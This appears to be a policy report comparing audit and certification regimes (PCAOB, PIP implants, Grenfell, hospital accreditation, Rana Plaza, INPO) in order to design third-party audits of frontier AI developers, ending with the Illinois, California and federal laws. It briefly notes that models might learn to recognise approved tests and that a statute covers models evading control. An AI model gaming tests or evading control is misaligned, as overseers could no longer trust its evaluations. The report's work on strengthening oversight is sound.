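### Reading the auditors' files

Regulators of financial auditors usually read the auditor's working papers to see whether the evidence supports the conclusion, rather than repeating the audit. In 2002, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to do this, after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and can fine auditors or ban them from auditing listed companies.

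Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with auditors whom it couldn't. Foreign companies listed in the United States need an auditor registered with the PCAOB, but some governments refused to let its inspectors into their countries, which created a natural experiment. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulation. The two groups had been similar before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the auditors open to inspection were simply better to start with. Countries that kept inspectors out may still have differed in other ways that affected audits.

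More warnings aren't always an improvement, because nervous auditors might issue them to healthy companies. DeFond and Lennox (2017) tested for this in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* by following audit firms over time. They found that when inspectors reported more deficiencies in a firm's audits of financial controls, the firm later failed more clients' controls. The extra failures included clients whose accounts did contain errors, so the auditors were catching real problems. Audit fees also rose, which suggests that the firms were doing more work.

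These two studies are the best evidence that a supervisor can oversee auditors effectively without repeating their audits. But the PCAOB has powers that many supervisors lack, so a voluntary review might achieve less. Researchers could also judge the auditors' opinions because companies sometimes have to correct their accounts later. If an AI auditor wrongly clears a model, there may be no such correction.

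### What a reviewer can see across many reports

A supervisor who reads many files can notice a pattern that no single client could. Allegations in 2026 about Delve, an American start-up, show why this might matter. Delve sells AI software that helps companies obtain security reports. One kind, the SOC 2 report, contains an accountant's opinion on how well a company protects its customers' data. Business customers often ask for it before signing a contract.

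An anonymous group describing itself as former customers of Delve compared reports listed in a leaked spreadsheet. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group alleged that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, including their grammatical errors, with only the client's name and logo changed. It also alleged that draft reports contained the auditor's conclusions before clients had submitted any evidence.

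Delve's founders deny the allegations. They called the reports a "coordinated smear campaign" and said the posts rely on fabricated claims and data taken out of context, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve has attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Templates could explain much of the repeated wording, but not any conclusions written before the evidence arrived. A reviewer could determine whether that happened by comparing the dates in the files.

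Licensing alone doesn't prevent careless reports of this kind. Only a licensed accountant may issue a SOC 2 report, and Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* says it gives the same level of assurance as a financial audit. Yet before the allegations appeared, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* had warned that accountants were signing reports within days or weeks, and that software companies that refer clients to them might promise those clients favourable results. The American Institute of CPAs has since told peer reviewers how to look for these risks. A very fast audit isn't necessarily a bad one, but supervisors can easily monitor speed as a warning sign.

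### How PIP kept its certificate

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants for roughly 300,000 women worldwide. European law required a "notified body", a certifier designated by a national government, to approve its quality system. In 1997, PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. The documents that TÜV Rheinland approved named a medical-grade silicone gel, but from about 2001 PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel that it mixed itself.

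TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff used the warning to hide the evidence. The auditors never tested an implant or examined the purchase records, which would have shown that PIP was buying far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold. TÜV Rheinland's certificate stayed in force until March 2010, when French government inspectors visited the factory after reports of ruptures and found the industrial gel. A British government review later concluded that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as others, though it found no evidence of a long-term danger to health.

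American inspectors had visited the factory in 2000 and sent PIP a public letter listing serious failings in how it made another type of implant. Surgeons in several countries had complained about ruptures well before 2010. But the certifier was checking whether the quality system matched its documents, and no one was responsible for passing it the surgeons' complaints or the American letter.

PIP went bankrupt, a French court convicted its founder of fraud, and many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland. The company replied that PIP had deceived it too and that it had done everything the law required. The courts took years to decide whether that was a good defence:

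- In 2013, a court in Toulon ordered TÜV Rheinland to compensate more than 1,600 women. An appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, France's highest civil court overturned that ruling in 2018, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found that the certifier had been negligent.
- In 2017, the European Court of Justice ruled on a German patient's claim for €40,000. It held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a product might break the rules. Germany's highest civil court then rejected the patient's claim.
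- In 2020, the same German court accepted in another case that patients could in principle claim damages from a negligent certifier.

Liability is supposed to make auditors careful by making them pay for the harm their carelessness causes. The Paris judgment came 11 years after the fraud ended and more than 20 years after the first visit, too late to affect an auditor's everyday decisions about what to inspect. The European ruling also shows that courts may hold a certifier only to the duties set out in law. European lawmakers have since specified more of those duties, and notified bodies must now visit medical device manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of the product.

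### The certificates for Grenfell Tower's cladding

On 14 June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. It spread up the outside of the building through cladding panels with a plastic core, fixed over combustible insulation. In its September 2024 final report, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the manufacturers had deliberately misled the market about how their products behaved in a fire. The bodies that certified the products failed to stop the manufacturers from doing so.

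Arconic, which made the panels, sold them in two forms. Builders could rivet them flat to a frame or fold them into boxes called cassettes, as they did at Grenfell. In French tests in 2004 and 2005, the cassettes burned much more fiercely than the riveted panels. Arconic didn't give the cassette results to the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private certifier. In 2008 the BBA issued a certificate for both forms, with a fire rating based on tests of the riveted panels.

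Most of the insulation came from Celotex. To pass a large fire test in 2014, the company added fire-resistant boards to the test wall at critical points, and the published test report did not mention them. The Inquiry found the testing laboratory complicit. LABC, an association of local building inspectors, then issued a certificate that helped Celotex sell the product for tall buildings. In 2009 LABC had also wrongly certified that a competing foam, some of which ended up on the tower, could count as a material of "limited combustibility".

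Arconic's concealment made the BBA's job harder, but the BBA and LABC could have found some of the problems without being told by a manufacturer. The BBA could have noticed that its own file contained no test of the cassettes, and LABC could have asked an expert whether plastic foam is combustible. The government had sponsored a test in 2001 in which panels with the same kind of core burned violently, but it kept the results confidential. According to the Inquiry, the BBA had an ingrained willingness to accommodate its customers, the manufacturers.

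The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which approves British certifiers, including the BBA, was supposed to prevent this. The Inquiry found that UKAS's assessments lacked rigour and relied too much on the candour of the organisations it assessed. The manufacturer chose what to show the certifier, and UKAS then took reassurance from the certifier's account of its own work. Another layer of oversight above UKAS would have achieved little if it had also relied on what it was told.

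The Inquiry recommended that a new construction regulator issue the certificates, that manufacturers give the regulator a product's full testing history, and that each certificate include all the test results that support it. An AI auditor also needs a full history. If a developer ran ten versions of a dangerous-capability test and showed the auditor only the three most reassuring results, even an honest auditor who made no mistakes could reach the wrong conclusion.

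### Who may audit an AI developer?

The White House accord of September 2026 calls for outside assessment but doesn't define who is qualified to do it, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry requirements, but the accord does have this gap. Desai also wants someone independent to review the quality of assessors' work, which would help more than a list of qualifications.

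Some parts of the field have standards for auditors. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006 in 2025 for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI. It sets out what their auditors need to know about AI and how they should plan and staff audits. An approval body such as UKAS can use it to decide which certifiers are competent. The standard wasn't written for groups that test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, so it leaves out much of the work that matters most for frontier developers.

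The European Union's AI Office wants a system for scoring the outside evaluators who help to assess the most capable general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The scores would cover evaluators' qualifications and independence. The Office discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should have expertise in both the relevant danger and testing models, and should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The participants asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence, and the Office says its views may change. Unlike a simple pass, a score could distinguish an evaluator with one small conflict of interest from one that depends on a developer for most of its income.

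The UK had more than 524 companies selling AI assurance in 2024, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), though specialist third-party firms were a fairly small part of the market. The roadmap compares three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance. Professional certification would test individual auditors, much as exams test accountants. Process certification would approve a method of auditing, whoever uses it. Accreditation, in the ISO sense, would approve the whole firm.

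Examining individual auditors, approving their methods and approving their firms would each help with a different problem. An exam could keep out people who don't understand AI, but a skilled auditor can still be afraid of losing a client. Approving a method would make results easier to compare, but it is risky while methods are changing so fast, because auditors might keep using an approved test after models had learned to recognise it. Approving firms lets a supervisor look at who pays them and how they handle conflicts of interest, though UKAS did this for the BBA and missed the problem.

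The ISO standard, the EU's proposed score and the British options all focus on whether an auditor is fit to do the work. They would be much less useful for checking whether a particular report is right. Gujarat's auditors, TÜV Rheinland and the BBA all had official approval, and it took repeat measurements, a surprise inspection and a public inquiry, respectively, to show what they had missed.

Repeating an audit should in one respect be easier for AI than for hospitals. A hospital changes between visits, which allowed accreditors to dispute the Medicare results. A developer can store an exact copy of the model and surrounding software that the first team tested, and a second team can test that copy months later with the same access. If the second team finds a dangerous ability that the first missed, the model already had it during the first audit. The second team may have found it only because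 it had more skill or better tools, so a supervisor should give it the same amount of time as the first team and ask whether the first team could reasonably have found the problem.

A second auditor can repeat only the tests of the model. If the first auditor reported that staff were properly monitoring the developer's AI agents in March, a second auditor who arrives in June can't observe that monitoring. To check that part of the audit, a supervisor would have to compare the first auditor's file with the developer's logs, which the developer would need to keep where it can't edit them.

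## Making findings lead to repair

Reporting that a hospital's fire doors don't close makes patients safer only once someone repairs the doors. In Norway, the sepsis inspectors checked twice whether hospitals had fixed the problems the inspections found, and treatment improved. In Gujarat, where the regulator rarely punished small breaches, making audits more honest hardly raised the share of pollution readings within the legal limit.

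A scheme can respond to an adverse finding in several ways, and many schemes combine them.

| Response | Why the organisation might make the repair | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | Managers didn't know about the problem | Managers already knew and didn't want to pay |
| Publication | Customers or staff may complain or leave | Nobody reads the report, or its readers can't do anything about it |
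| Dated repair plan and return visit | The auditor will come back and look | Deadlines pass without consequences |
| Higher insurance premiums | The repair costs less than the extra premium | The insurer never sees the report, or doesn't cover the harm |
| Loss of business | Customers won't buy until the repair is done | Other customers don't mind the hazard |
| Fine | The repair costs less than the fine | The fine is too small |
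| Suspension | The organisation can't operate, or loses its certificate | The penalty is so drastic that nobody uses it |

### Hospitals rarely lose their accreditation

An accreditor's strongest penalty is to withdraw accreditation, and the Joint Commission almost never does it. *The Wall Street Journal* compared the Commission's decisions with government inspectors' findings at the same hospitals. It found that about 350 accredited hospitals were violating Medicare's requirements in 2014 and that the Commission revoked accreditation at about 1 per cent of them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission rarely revokes accreditation from hospitals that put patients at risk*.

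The newspaper later found much the same in psychiatric hospitals, according to KFF Health News' *Despite Safety Violations Linked To Deaths, Psychiatric Hospitals Remain Fully Accredited*. In the 2014 and 2015 fiscal years, the Commission revoked or denied full accreditation at fewer than 1 per cent of the psychiatric hospitals it oversaw. State inspectors found violations severe enough to put federal funding at risk at about 16 per cent of them each year.

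Many of these hospitals may have kept their accreditation by correcting the faults, and closing a town's only hospital could do more harm than the faults did. But Healthcare Dive reported that more than a third of the 350 hospitals had further violations in 2015 and 2016. This suggests that some repairs didn't last, although the figures don't show whether the later violations were the same ones, or how often hospitals with a clean record in 2014 later broke the rules.

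The public may also not learn that anything is wrong. A pregnant woman with pre-eclampsia died at Cooley Dickinson Hospital in Massachusetts after staff failed to treat her high blood pressure. Medicare later threatened to cut off the hospital's funding, but the hospital could still claim full accreditation.

An accreditor can also make penalties rarer by changing its rules. In 2006, the Joint Commission raised the number of deficiencies a hospital could have before facing a sanction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hospitals’ Watchdog Raises Violation Threshold*.

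A smaller penalty that the accreditor really uses could be more effective. Suppose that losing accreditation would cost a hospital $50 million, but only 1 per cent of hospitals with serious faults lose it. The expected cost of leaving a fault alone is then

0.01 × $50 million = $500,000.

If 80 per cent of these hospitals instead had to pay a $1 million fine, the expected cost per hospital would be $800,000, although the fine is only a fiftieth of the larger penalty. An accreditor could also charge a hospital for extra visits until it makes the repair, or suspend approval of a single ward.

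### What one press release can do

Publicizing violations costs a regulator very little, and there is good evidence that it can work. In 2009, OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade magazines about the workplaces it had fined most heavily. The cutoff was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others.

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA was far more likely to issue a press release about the first. Johnson compared what inspectors later found at other workplaces nearby in the same sector. If those near the workplaces fined $41,000 improved more, the publicity was probably the reason.

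A press release led to 73 per cent fewer violations at similar workplaces within five kilometres, about 36 per cent fewer within ten kilometres and about 30 per cent fewer within 50, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). Injuries fell too, so employers weren't just improving their paperwork.

Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The number is so high because a press release reaches many workplaces at once. In slides from 2022, Johnson reports that workplaces within 50 kilometres improved 75 per cent as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them. If there were 280 of them, for example, the total improvement would be equal to that from

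0.75 × 280 = 210 inspections.

This comparison is rough. In a 2017 draft, Johnson put the figure at "at least 40" and called that conservative. The comparison also seems to count only an inspection's effect on the inspected workplace, but inspections can deter others too. In a study by Shimshack and Ward that the draft cites, environmental inspections that ended in a fine substantially reduced violations across the whole state, while those without a fine had no detectable effect. OSHA also can't replace inspections with press releases, since every release depended on an inspection and a large fine.

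Publicity also depends on readers who can act on it. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that workplaces improved only in areas where unions were strong, probably because bad publicity gave workers a stronger case for safer conditions and unions helped them press it. Publishing clinics' grades made no difference in Kenya, perhaps because patients with only one affordable clinic nearby could do little with the information.

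Publicity about one AI developer would probably have a smaller effect on others. There are only a few frontier developers, and the press already covers them constantly, so their managers would already know that the public might hear about their failings. But AI researchers are hard to replace and can easily find another job, so they may have as much influence over their employers as a union would, as long as they can read the findings.

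### Factory safety before and after Rana Plaza

In April 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building in Bangladesh that housed clothing factories, collapsed and killed 1,138 workers, by Just Style's count. Western brands had been sending auditors to their suppliers in the country for years. According to the Maquila Solidarity Network, nearly every mass-fatality disaster in Bangladesh's garment industry, including Rana Plaza, happened in factories that industry auditors had repeatedly inspected. The Network, a labour-rights group, signed the agreement reached after the collapse as a witness, so it had a stake in showing that the old system had failed. Still, the audits clearly didn't get people out of a dangerous building. They mostly dealt with working conditions such as pay and hours, and brands usually kept the results private.

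In May 2013, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which differed from the earlier audits in several ways:

- The brands signed a legally binding contract for five years, and unions could take a brand to arbitration if it broke its promises.
- Engineers who were independent of the factories inspected them for fire, electrical and structural hazards.
- The Accord published its inspection reports and a repair plan for each factory.
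- Inspectors returned to check the repairs, making more than 7,000 follow-up visits to about 1,600 factories.
- If a factory refused to make repairs, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it.

The factories made most of the repairs, but slowly. The first inspections took place in 2014 and 2015, and 77 per cent of hazards were "reported or verified as fixed" in May 2017, according to the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2017). The Daily Star's *82pc remediation complete* reported that the share had risen to 82 per cent by January 2018 and that 127 factories had finished everything on their original lists.

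A high overall repair rate can hide a lack of progress on the most serious hazards. A factory with 100 faults might repair 82 loose wires and blocked corridors and leave 18 cracked columns. Similarly, when the Accord's overall repair rate was 82 per cent, progress on installing fire detection and prevention systems was only 41 per cent. NYU Stern (2017) found that most of the completed repairs were electrical, while repairs to structural faults, the kind that brought down Rana Plaza, lagged considerably. These repairs cost more and take longer, so some delay was to be expected. Since January 2026, the Accord's successor, the International Accord, has separately reported progress on the repairs most likely to save lives.

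Deaths seem to have fallen too. Fires in Bangladeshi garment factories killed 414 workers between 2006 and 2009, or more than 100 a year. A campaigner from the Clean Clothes Campaign, quoted in Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved*, said that safety problems in garment factories killed about 40 workers in the five years after Rana Plaza. This is a large improvement if the counts are comparable, but it is a before-and-after comparison by a group that had campaigned for the Accord. Deaths in this industry are also concentrated in a few disasters, so one more collapse would have reversed the result.

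A group of mostly American companies, including Gap, set up a separate programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, without unions as partners. In early 2017 both programmes reported repair rates of about 75 per cent, and the Alliance claimed 93 per cent when it closed. Each counted its own repairs and inspected different factories, so the figures don't show which was better. But the similar rates make it less likely that the unions' right to go to arbitration was decisive. Both programmes tracked repairs and barred uncooperative factories from selling to any member.

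The brands' threat was much stronger because they acted together. Suppose fire doors and sprinklers would cost a factory $300,000, and each of its ten customers brings it $50,000 in profit a year. If only one customer insists on the repairs, the owner may prefer to lose that customer. If all ten would leave, the owner would lose $500,000 a year by refusing, and the profit kept by making the repairs would cover their cost in about seven months.

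A small factory that needed the same repairs but made only $50,000 a year in profit might close, and its workers would lose their jobs. Or it might sell to companies outside the Accord and leave the hazard in place. The Accord excluded more than 100 factories, and a high repair rate among those that remained doesn't measure what happened to workers in the others. Brands could reduce this problem by helping to pay for repairs or by promising several years of orders to factories that made them.

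Large customers of AI developers, such as banks, hospitals and governments, could make a similar agreement, promising not to use a new model until its developer had fixed the serious problems auditors found. They would need alternatives, which they have as long as several companies sell models of similar quality.

### Confidential grades for nuclear plants

The US nuclear industry took nearly the opposite approach to publicity. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the utilities that ran nuclear plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described it in *Changing Business as Usual*.

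About every two years, INPO sent a team of around 20 people to each plant. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for at least 18 months, and a third were staff of other utilities who joined for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks preparing, two weeks at the plant, and another week or two writing and reviewing the report. INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

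The public never saw the grades, but the people with the most influence over each plant did. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. A plant graded 5 had to shut down, but INPO had not given that grade since the late 1980s.

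Bad grades also cost money. The utilities insured their plants through a company they jointly owned, which could see INPO's grades and charged the best plants lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from another source, and would probably have lost its coverage.

INPO's system did work against a powerful member at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, but it took more than three years and a government order. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems there, including workers asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections, but it wasn't satisfied with the response. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) eventually ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the utility's plan for restarting it, and several top executives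 lost their jobs in 1988.

The number of accidents INPO has prevented is much harder to estimate. American plants have become more reliable since it began, with fewer emergency shutdowns. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that the country has had no nuclear accident since then, and that the NRC's chair credits INPO for the high level of safety. But every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member, so there is no comparison group. The utilities also learned from Three Mile Island, and the NRC changed its own methods. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), by the industry's trade association, NEI, lists INPO as one of several causes of the improvement.

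The lack of accidents is weak evidence by itself. About 100 reactors running for 30 years make 3,000 reactor-years. If the chance of a serious accident were one in 3,000 per reactor-year, there would be a 37 per cent chance of seeing none in that time, even if INPO had done nothing. Researchers could learn more by checking whether plants that received a bad grade then improved faster than similar plants with slightly better grades, but they would need INPO's confidential records.

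The system also relies on conditions that may not hold for AI. American utilities often serve different regions, so they could help a struggling plant without losing customers to it. AI developers compete directly and would be reluctant to show rivals how their models work. The nuclear insurer covered damage to the plant itself, so it had a reason to care about any accident that wrecked a reactor. A dangerous AI model could do great harm to other people without damaging its developer's data centres.

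AI developers do share one of the utilities' motives for cooperating, which is that a disaster at one company might turn the public against the whole industry. That motive may not be enough to make every developer join. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a government programme for new reactors took part in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, and some others thought it was too early to commit. If the most careless AI developers also stayed out, peer pressure would mainly reach the companies that needed it least.

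### Should the findings be public?

The usual argument for confidentiality is that people are more honest when they don't expect their words to be published. An engineer might tell an INPO inspector about a near miss that the company would have hidden from a journalist. Hospital accreditors argued similarly in 2017, when Medicare proposed to make them publish their survey reports. According to Dolbey, a software company, they said publication would damage their cooperation with hospitals on patient safety. CMS, which runs Medicare, dropped the plan, but it does publish state inspectors' reports on hospitals that are substantially out of compliance.

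Confidentiality could reduce harm even if it made companies less likely to fix each problem. Suppose a company knows of 100 hazards. If reports are public, it tells the auditor about 40 of them and fixes 80 per cent of those, which makes 32 repairs. If reports are confidential, it tells the auditor about 80. It would then make more repairs as long as it fixed more than 40 per cent of them, because

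80 × 0.4 = 32.

Nobody has measured these percentages for AI developers. But as the calculation shows, supporters of confidentiality need to establish that it leads companies to fix more problems, because companies might disclose more in private and then do nothing about what they disclosed.

INPO kept its findings confidential, but utilities still faced pressure to act on them. Executives at other utilities knew the grades, the insurer could use them to set premiums, and INPO told the NRC about serious problems. A report seen only by the auditor and the company that pays for it creates none of this pressure. In Bangladesh, brands had such reports before the Rana Plaza building collapsed, but workers who might have refused to enter a dangerous building could not read them.

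Secrecy also prevents others from learning. INPO shares lessons from a plant with the whole industry after removing the plant's name. The British government kept its 2001 fire test confidential, so the test did not help the people who chose Grenfell Tower's cladding.

AI auditors have an extra reason to keep some details private, because a full description of how to get round a safeguard could help criminals do it. Computer security researchers have long had the same problem. They often tell a company about a flaw privately and give it a fixed time, commonly 90 days, before they publish. An AI auditor could do the same, and publish the existence and seriousness of a finding before the technical details. The government could receive everything immediately.

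The developer should not be able to decide which findings become public. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to keep full editorial control. A contract that lets a developer end an evaluation at any time would undermine this, since the developer could withdraw just before an adverse report. Such a contract might persuade more developers to take part, but the evaluator should at least be free to say that the developer ended the work early.

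### What AI companies did about 179 findings

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues looked for signs that companies had acted on outside evaluators' findings about AI models. They collected reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and searched for public responses to the most serious findings.

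| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific, proportionate public response | 154 |

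Developers had publicly and adequately responded to only 25 of the 179 significant-risk findings, or 14 per cent. A response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on who could use the model. The company also had to document the mitigation publicly and explicitly link it to the finding. Casper and colleagues found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of these cases involved binding action.

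Developers did not necessarily ignore the other 154 findings. A developer might block a method of getting past its safeguards and say nothing, because announcing the fix would help criminals find similar weaknesses. It might fix the problem in its next model without crediting the evaluator, or withdraw the old model for other reasons. It might also think the finding was wrong. In any of these cases, someone searching public documents might find no qualifying response.

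Public documents about evaluations are also vague. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and say little about their methods. A company that doesn't name its evaluator is unlikely to explain which findings led to changes.

The estimated number of unfixed problems therefore depends on how often developers announce their fixes. If they announce half of them, the 25 documented responses would imply about 50 fixes in total, leaving 129 findings unfixed. If they announce only one in five, there would be about 125 fixes and 54 unfixed findings. Half seems more realistic because companies like to publicise their safety work, but there are no good data on this.

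The error could also be in the opposite direction, because a company may announce a new safeguard that doesn't work, and the study's definition didn't require anyone to test it. The study does establish that the public usually can't tell whether a developer has dealt with a serious finding. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes.

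A simple version would require the developer to answer each serious finding by a set date. The developer could describe the repair, dispute the finding, or accept the risk and explain why. The auditor would test the repair and publish whether the finding was still open. This would work even for fixes that must stay secret, because the auditor could confirm that a repair worked without describing it. If the developer disputed the finding, a second auditor could repeat the test on a stored copy of the model.

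Some developers will miss the deadline, so the scheme needs a penalty that regulators are willing to use. They would probably hesitate to shut down a whole company, which would be as drastic as closing a town's only hospital. They could more easily stop the developer from offering one dangerous feature, or from using the model for certain internal work, until the auditor had confirmed the repair. Any fines allowed by a law such as the one in Illinois should grow with each week of delay, because a developer that earns billions from a model could treat a single fixed fine as a fee for leaving the problem alone.

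## Comparing AI audit laws and proposals with the evidence

Illinois will be able to fine a developer up to $1 million for skipping its yearly safety audit, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The larger fine is at most 0.6 per cent of yearly revenue for the companies the law covers, and 0.006 per cent for one with revenue of $50 billion. A bill in Congress would allow fines of up to $1 million a day. No developer has been audited under either, but both specify many of the design choices that mattered in hospitals, factories and pollution control, so we can make some predictions about how they will perform.

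### Illinois: yearly audits from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed the act on 6 July 2026 and that the other states with similar laws, California and New York, do not require an audit.

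The Act covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. From January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks, and hire a third party every year to check its compliance.

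The Act lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets the developer decide what to say about them. For example, the framework must define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the developer decides how high to set them. The auditor will therefore judge each developer largely against the developer's own promises. Illinois can also fine developers for breaking their frameworks, which gives them another reason to commit to less.

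The developer chooses the auditor and is allowed to pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but the developer can hire someone else after an unwelcome report. Auditors need no licence, and the Act does not provide for anyone to repeat their work. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but those who audit frontier models have not yet agreed on any.

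Auditors may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work. The Act does not specifically mention interviews with staff or access to the models. The developer can restrict note-taking and copying, and require auditors to read documents on its premises.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, with an explanation of the redactions, within 30 days of receiving the report. State officials who ask for the report also get a redacted copy, so they may have to judge whether a redaction is justified without seeing what it hides. The auditor can recommend improvements, but the Act doesn't set a deadline for making them.

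The Act also protects some employees who report dangers. In the version the Illinois General Assembly engrossed before final passage, this protection covers reports to state or federal authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to the outside auditor. An engineer who tells the auditor about a disabled monitoring system might therefore have less protection than one who tells the attorney general, although the state's general whistleblower law still applies.

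### California and Virginia: rules for auditors

California's SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, takes almost the opposite approach (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). It directs a state agency to decide by January 2028 who qualifies as an "independent verification organization". The agency must consider applicants' expertise, conflicts of interest and independence, and set procedures for suspending those that fall short. But developers don't have to hire one of these organizations, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office, describes the scheme as voluntary.

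Legislators twice weakened the legal protection that the bill offered audited developers. An early version would have given developers a defence against lawsuits if a verifier had certified their model. A later version replaced this with a presumption that they had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case. This removed one of the bill's biggest dangers, since a certificate that protects against lawsuits is especially valuable to a company with an unsafe product.

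The second change was less helpful. It moved California from auditing the product toward auditing the management system. An earlier version of the bill defined an audit as a check of whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final law defines it as a check of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. The agency must also set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers have expertise the state needs, but they will help write the rules for their own companies' auditors.

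A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026) shows that the governor approved the bill on 8 April and that it took effect on 1 July. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

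### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, a U.S. House bill, would create two kinds of check. One is a yearly audit for developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million. Most of the wording matches the Illinois law, but the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and auditors could talk to staff and examine systems.

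The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier. It would report at least every six months on whether their safeguards were adequate, including for models that only their own staff use. Several features address problems that damaged older schemes:

- The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't suppress it.
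- The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems. The verifier would then have a week to judge whether the plan was good enough.
- The government could order another assessment to check the findings or see whether the developer had made the repairs.
- The verifier could hire specialists for parts of the work. One organisation wouldn't need to be expert in both biological weapons and hacking.
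- A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix.

The licence rule gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems only if someone else is likely to find out when they don't. The bill allows repeat assessments but doesn't require them, and the same organisation could carry them out. The developer would still choose its verifier. Victims of a disaster could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so fear of a lawsuit would do little to discourage carelessness.

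The standard for passing is also hard to apply. Safeguards would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $100 billion in benefits a year and could cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. If the yearly chance of the disaster is one in 1,000, the expected loss is

$10 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $10 billion,

and the model passes. If the chance is one in 50, the expected loss is $200 billion and it fails. Nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to tell these cases apart, so a verifier that wanted to please its client could honestly defend either answer.

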